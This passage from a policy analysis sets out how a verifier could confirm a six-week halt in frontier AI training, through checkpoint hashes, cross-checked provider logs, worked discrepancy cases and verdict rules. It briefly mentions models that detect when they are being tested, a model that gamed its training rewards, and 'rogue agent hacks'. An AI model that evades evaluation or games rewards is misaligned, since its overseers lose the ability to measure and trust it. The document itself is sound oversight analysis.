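AI-assisted code review suits this situation better. An AI reviewer would read the developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to the inspectors, so trade secrets would stay inside the company. Scher sees difficulty in confirming that the review happens every time and in ensuring that the AI is competent and resists manipulation. The developer could also show the reviewer one program and run another. To prevent this, the serving machines could be set to start only programs whose hashes the reviewer had approved, though the verifier would have to check that the developer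 hadn't switched off this restriction.

Monitoring software on staff computers seems excessive for a voluntary six-week halt. It would expose private messages and probably make employees less willing to cooperate with the verifier.

If a government wanted to stop research as well as training, it would need the intrusive measures much more. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A cloud provider would be very unlikely to notice work on that scale.

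### Custody of model checkpoints

The developer could also pretend to stop its 300,000-chip run, secretly continue it on other chips and pick up the improved model after the halt. Tracking the developer's checkpoints would make this harder.

On January 4, the developer would list every checkpoint from its unfinished runs, with its storage location and the number of training steps completed. It would give the verifier a hash of each file. The verifier shouldn't hold the checkpoints, because thieves would then have another place to steal them from. The developer should also make the files read-only and log every attempt to open them.

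When the run restarts, the developer has to begin from a checkpoint on the list, which the verifier can confirm by recalculating the checkpoint's hash. The verifier can then have the developer rerun a short stretch of training from that checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint the run saved. If each step takes a second on 300,000 chips, rerunning 60 steps on 5,000 chips would take about an hour. The results can differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because chips may round numbers differently, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept.

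These checks would remove most of the benefit of secretly continuing the run, because the developer would have to discard the additional training when it restarted. They can't prevent secret copies, since a hash shows whether a file has changed but not how many copies exist. The developer could train a copy and use that copy's answers to train the official model, or it could start a new run that wasn't on the list.

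Testing new models after the halt might expose this kind of cheating. Scher suggests looking for improvements that a company's declared training and research can't explain. But researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities very well from the resources that go into it, and some models can detect when they are being tested. He therefore considers a surprising score a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

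### Comparing the two sets of records

The developer should submit its log each day without seeing what the providers have sent. It knows roughly how busy its own chips are, so it could invent plausible entries, but it would struggle more to make them fit power and network readings it hasn't seen. The auditor can also compare the token counts with customers' bills, which the developer would find hard to fake for thousands of companies.

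Suppose the developer's log for January 12 lists 20,000 chips at B as serving a finished model for eight hours and processing 114 billion tokens. The model uses 500 billion weights per token, so this should take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. B's readings show chips with the same 20,000 serial numbers running at 20% utilisation, which also gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The chips worked in small groups, and traffic rose and fell with the business day. The developer billed customers for 105 billion of the tokens and logged the other 9 billion to its own staff. These records leave little room for a hidden training job, so the auditor can count these chip-hours as serving in the four-provider ledger.

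Ten days later, the log lists 9,000 chips at C as serving the same model from 01:00 to 07:00. Processing the 25 billion tokens it records would take 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, but C's readings show 40% utilisation, which comes to 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. The log does not account for the other 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.5% of the halt's limit, but the same gap every night for six weeks would add up to about a fifth of it.

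C can't tell what the chips were running, because its readings are consistent with several kinds of work. The auditor would ask for the program, the files it wrote and the name of whoever launched it. If the program was a misuse classifier that nobody had logged, it would have read customers' answers and written a short verdict on each, and the developer would then correct the log. If the program instead wrote, graded and stored thousands of attempts at the same problems, the developer was generating data for reinforcement learning, which the halt clause forbids.

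A mismatch in the other direction could be more serious. If the developer's log included a job on 3,000 chips whose serial numbers appeared in no provider's records, either a provider had left them out or the developer had a cluster that wasn't on the list. A developer hiding a cluster would try to keep it out of the log, but its engineers and AI agents make thousands of entries a day, and one who didn't know the cluster was secret might log a job on it.

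## Running the halt from notice to resumption

A mismatch between two sets of records is only useful if somebody has to explain it before the halt ends. A six-week halt leaves little time to argue about procedure, so the parties should agree beforehand who sends which records, by when, and what happens if someone fails to send them.

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training without a public timetable, and announced the pauses after they had started to lift them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks that covered only the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model practises) for unreleased models. *Anthropic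 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### An illustrative calendar

This calendar is an illustration based on the dates in the halt clause. No developer, provider or regulator has agreed to it.

| Date | What happens |
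|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | The developer signs a waiver that covers any cloud provider and deposits the auditor's fee |
| 14 December | Providers list the developer's chips without seeing its own list |
| 21 December | The developer names its companies and contractors; providers start keeping baseline logs |
| 30 December | The verifier settles the chip list; all parties sign the rules for discrepancies |
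| 4 January 2027, 00:00 UTC | Training stops outside the permitted cluster; the developer hands over its list of stopped jobs and the hashes of its checkpoints |
| Every day | Providers and the developer send their logs separately |
| Every Monday from 11 January | Providers sign a statement for the past week; the auditor updates the ledger and chip list and draws 50 chips for inspection |
| 25 January | The verifier tells the developer which open questions could delay the end |
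| 15 February | Providers send the last logs and sign their final statements |
| 18 February | The verifier publishes its report; training restarts from a recorded checkpoint |
| 25 February | The verifier reports whether its monitors detected the restart |
| 29 March | The halt ends by this date at the latest |

The halt overruns by three days because the clause requires complete records, and the records for 14 February can't arrive until that day ends. Three days should be enough if the auditor has checked the earlier records week by week.

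The 50 weekly inspections check that the chips exist. If 1% of the listed chips were missing or fake, 300 random inspections over six weeks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors should also make sure the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men staged non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

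At the start of the halt, the developer should save a checkpoint, stop the 300,000-chip run and leave the chips idle for an hour before giving them other work. The idle hour would cost $600,000 in rent at $2 per chip-hour. Power use would fall from about 270 megawatts to 90 if A's chips draw as much as C's, and the drop would be clear in the power records. A should warn the grid operator before the run stops.

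### What to do with the largest cluster

*Powering the chips down* gives the best evidence, provided that A cuts the power and doesn't just leave them idle. If the chips are idle, a hidden job on 6,890 of them would add about 4 megawatts to the site's 90, which is easy to miss. If they are off, the same job would draw about 6 megawatts at a site that should be using almost none. Scher and colleagues would require chips to be powered down wherever inspectors can't establish what they are doing, with continuous checks that they stay off.

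The developer would still owe about $605 million in rent and earn nothing from the chips. Switching them off also makes it harder to tell a real server from a fake, so inspectors should check a sample beforehand and seal the racks. Some hardware will probably fail when the power comes back.

*Reassigning the cluster to serving* costs the developer least, but the evidence is weaker because it depends on telling serving from training. The cluster could also return to training within minutes. A can reduce this risk by disabling the fast network links between groups of more than 512 chips. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the bandwidth between chips. Neither measure would rule out training methods that need little communication.

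Customers also may not need so much extra capacity. The 300,000 chips would increase the developer's serving fleet by at least 43%, and its researchers would be tempted to use the surplus to generate training data.

If the computing were *rented to other customers*, A's allocation records would show that the developer no longer held the chips. Short-term computing sold at a premium in 2026, so the developer might recover all of its rent. But the new tenants may train models, so signs of training at the site would no longer show that the developer had broken the halt, and these tenants haven't agreed to share their records. A tenant could also be a front for the developer, or a rival that the halt would help to train faster.

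The best choice for the invented developer is to reassign the chips with their long-range links disabled and power down any that customers don't need. Renting them out makes sense only if the halt is meant to restrain this one company and A knows who owns each new tenant.

### Deadlines and escalation

Scher and colleagues propose that a country acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain it within five days. They based this timeline on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and shortened it because digital developments spread quickly. Five days is still too long for this halt, since D's 100,000 chips could reach the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in under three days.

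During the halt, the developer or provider could have 12 hours to acknowledge a question and 48 hours to send the records that answer it. The developer would also have to stop an unexplained job before the chips involved could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. That would take about four days if the job runs on 7,000 chips, but seven hours if it runs on 100,000.

OpenAI has a much stricter rule for dangerous behaviour by its own models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. That deadline would be unrealistic when several companies have to find and compare records, but the rule rightly requires whoever wants to continue to show that continuing is safe.

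If the answers don't settle a question, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of tougher steps: a focused investigation of the site or staff concerned, more intrusive checks than the rules normally allow, and a precautionary shutdown. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a developer can't build up a serious violation from several doubtful ones.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The same rate over six weeks would allow only two visits, too few for the developer's eight sites. A cap of one visit per site plus a few in reserve seems more reasonable.

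The draft treaty also lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours. That could stop people from removing chips, but an engineer on another continent could still delete a training job. The verifier should therefore ask the provider to copy and lock the relevant records before the verifier tells the developer that there is a question.

Investigators should get approval from someone outside the investigation before they close a discrepancy. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long.

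### Unexplained utilisation at provider B

At 02:00 UTC on 26 January, utilisation on 12,000 of B's chips rises from 20% to 40% and stays there. The developer has logged these chips as serving. At this rate they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 hours, so the developer has until noon on 28 January to explain the change or stop the work.

A customer may have ordered a big overnight job, or B may be testing chips after a repair. A software update could also have made the counters misreport. The auditor asks B for rack power readings and network records, and asks the developer for the program, the customer's invoice and the name of the person who launched the job.

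The power readings rose too, so the counters are right. The invoice shows that a customer ordered summaries of a large archive. Most of the chips are working in groups of eight, but one group of 200 is exchanging data steadily. The developer discovers that an engineer started a fine-tuning job there instead of on the permitted cluster, and stops it after ten hours.

The finding is that 11,800 chips were serving and 200 were training in violation of the clause. The training job performed about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the limit. Because of this job, the clause as written would extend the halt to 29 March. In the passage that StanislavKrym copied, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a large penalty for a small mistake would give engineers a strong reason not to report it.

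The parties should therefore add an exception before the halt starts. The verifier could record a job as a minor violation if it used less than 10²² FLOP and the developer deletes the resulting weights. A combined limit of 10²³ FLOP for all such jobs would stop the developer from using the exception repeatedly.

### A new account at a fifth provider

In December, E, a small cloud provider, told the verifier that it supplied nothing to the developer. On 1 February, E searches its accounts again and finds that one of the developer's declared subsidiaries has been renting 3,000 H100-equivalents since 20 January. Those chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, which is over a tenth of the limit, so the developer has to stop its jobs at E until the verifier knows what they are.

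The subsidiary may have needed chips in E's country for a customer whose data can't leave that country. A reseller may have opened a trial account in the subsidiary's name, or E may have confused two companies with similar names. The December waiver covers any provider, so E can send its records immediately. The auditor asks for the contract, the source of the payments, the allocation and power records, and any traffic between E and the developer's other sites. An inspector visits within 24 hours and has the developer's staff show which model is on the machines.

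The model is a translation system that the subsidiary finished in 2025. E's records show small groups of chips answering requests from local customers. The auditor finds that no forbidden training took place, but that the developer broke the rule that a cluster must be listed before it runs its first job. The auditor adds the chips to the ledger from 20 January, and the jobs can restart.

If E had deleted its readings, the 36,000 chip-days would have gone into the residual, where they would make up less than 0.1% of the developer's total. The verifier should be far more worried if the developer had never declared the company that opened the account. In that case, it should interview whoever approved the payments and ask other small clouds about customers with the same owner or bank account.

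### Missing records from provider D

At 09:00 on 5 February, D stops sending records. Its export system may have failed, its lawyers may be worried about other tenants' data, or it may be protecting an important customer.

The verifier first checks whether D is still sending its hourly hash codes. If it is, D is still recording and can have until 8 February to deliver the records. Here the codes have stopped too, so the seven-hour limit for D's chips applies. At 16:00 the developer stops its jobs there and sends customers' requests to other providers. The electricity supplier confirms that D's power draw has fallen by about 60 megawatts, and an inspector visits both of D's buildings to check that the chips stay idle.

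On 9 February, D reports that a security update broke its recording system. D has repaired the system but has no readings from the seven hours before the developer stopped work. The auditor adds about 29,000 chip-days to the residual, or 0.07% of the total.

If D had refused, the verifier would have named it in the final report and sought a fine of up to about $403 million, twice D's six-week rent. The verdict would depend more on the developer's response. If the developer had kept its jobs running without records until 15 February, D's chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Stopping the jobs would limit the gap in the records to seven hours, and the verifier could still reach a verdict if the clause exempts records that a provider withholds. An obstructive provider could still do the developer some harm, because the developer would pay about $4.8 million a day for idle chips.

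### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Minimum evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Records from every provider explain all but 0.35% of chip-time; the developer's log and the verifier's sensors agree with them; no discrepancy is open | Halt ends |
| Consistent with a halt | Every provider has sent records and nothing points to forbidden training; more than 0.35% of chip-time is unexplained, but it is scattered, with no connected group large enough for a run at the limit | Halt ends |
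| Unresolved | A gap or unanswered question could hide a run at the limit, and the deadline has passed | Halt continues, until 29 March at the latest |
| Breached | The developer admits forbidden training beyond the minor exception, or two independent kinds of record show it and the developer has had 48 hours to respond | Halt continues; penalties apply |

The 0.35% threshold allows for a hidden run that uses 8-bit numbers.

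The verifier should give a separate verdict on each question. If 1% of its chip-time is unexplained, the hypothetical developer could get "confirmed" for stopping its 300,000-chip run but at best "consistent with a halt" for keeping to the 10²⁵ FLOP limit. Company auditors can choose from a similar range of opinions, and can decline to give one if they can't get enough evidence.

The report needs a separate entry for any refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses, and that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. The second approach suits this halt better because the developer would be penalized for blocking an inspection, while the verdict on training would stay "unresolved" unless other evidence showed a breach.

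### What the verifier can publish

Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports although it has to protect industrial secrets. The verifier could likewise publish the halt clause, the verdicts, the number of providers and the rounded share of chip-time that the records account for. It could also describe each discrepancy in general terms, such as "a customer's large overnight order", and list the kinds of information it has left out.

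It should withhold customers' names, site addresses, serial numbers, hourly usage and separate figures for each provider. Rivals could use some of these to estimate demand for the developer's models, and thieves or saboteurs could use others. Sensor positions and alarm thresholds should also stay secret, because knowing them would help the next developer cheat.

During the halt, the verifier should say publicly only whether the records are arriving, because the developer's share price could fall over an alarm that turns out to be a repair test. For the same reason, the final report should come out at a fixed time when markets are closed. The verifier can still safely publish one hash of the whole checkpoint list on 4 January, so that neither side can replace the list unnoticed.

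### Restarting training

The summer pauses ended gradually. OpenAI cleared its research jobs one at a time, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause. Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is also fairly routine. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared.

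On 18 February, once the verifier has checked the hash of the invented developer's chosen checkpoint, A turns the long-range network links back on in stages. The verifier should keep its monitors running for another week to test them during the restart. They should raise an alarm soon after the first large block of chips begins training. If they don't, the lack of alarms over the previous six weeks is poor evidence that training had stopped, and the verifier should reconsider any verdict that relied on it.

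The clause lets training resume once the records are in order, even if the developer has made nothing safer. Anthropic was stricter when it moved staff to security work in spring 2026, requiring each team to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. If the purpose of a halt is to allow time for safety work, the parties should agree in writing before 4 January what that work is, and the evaluators inside the company should check it before the run restarts.
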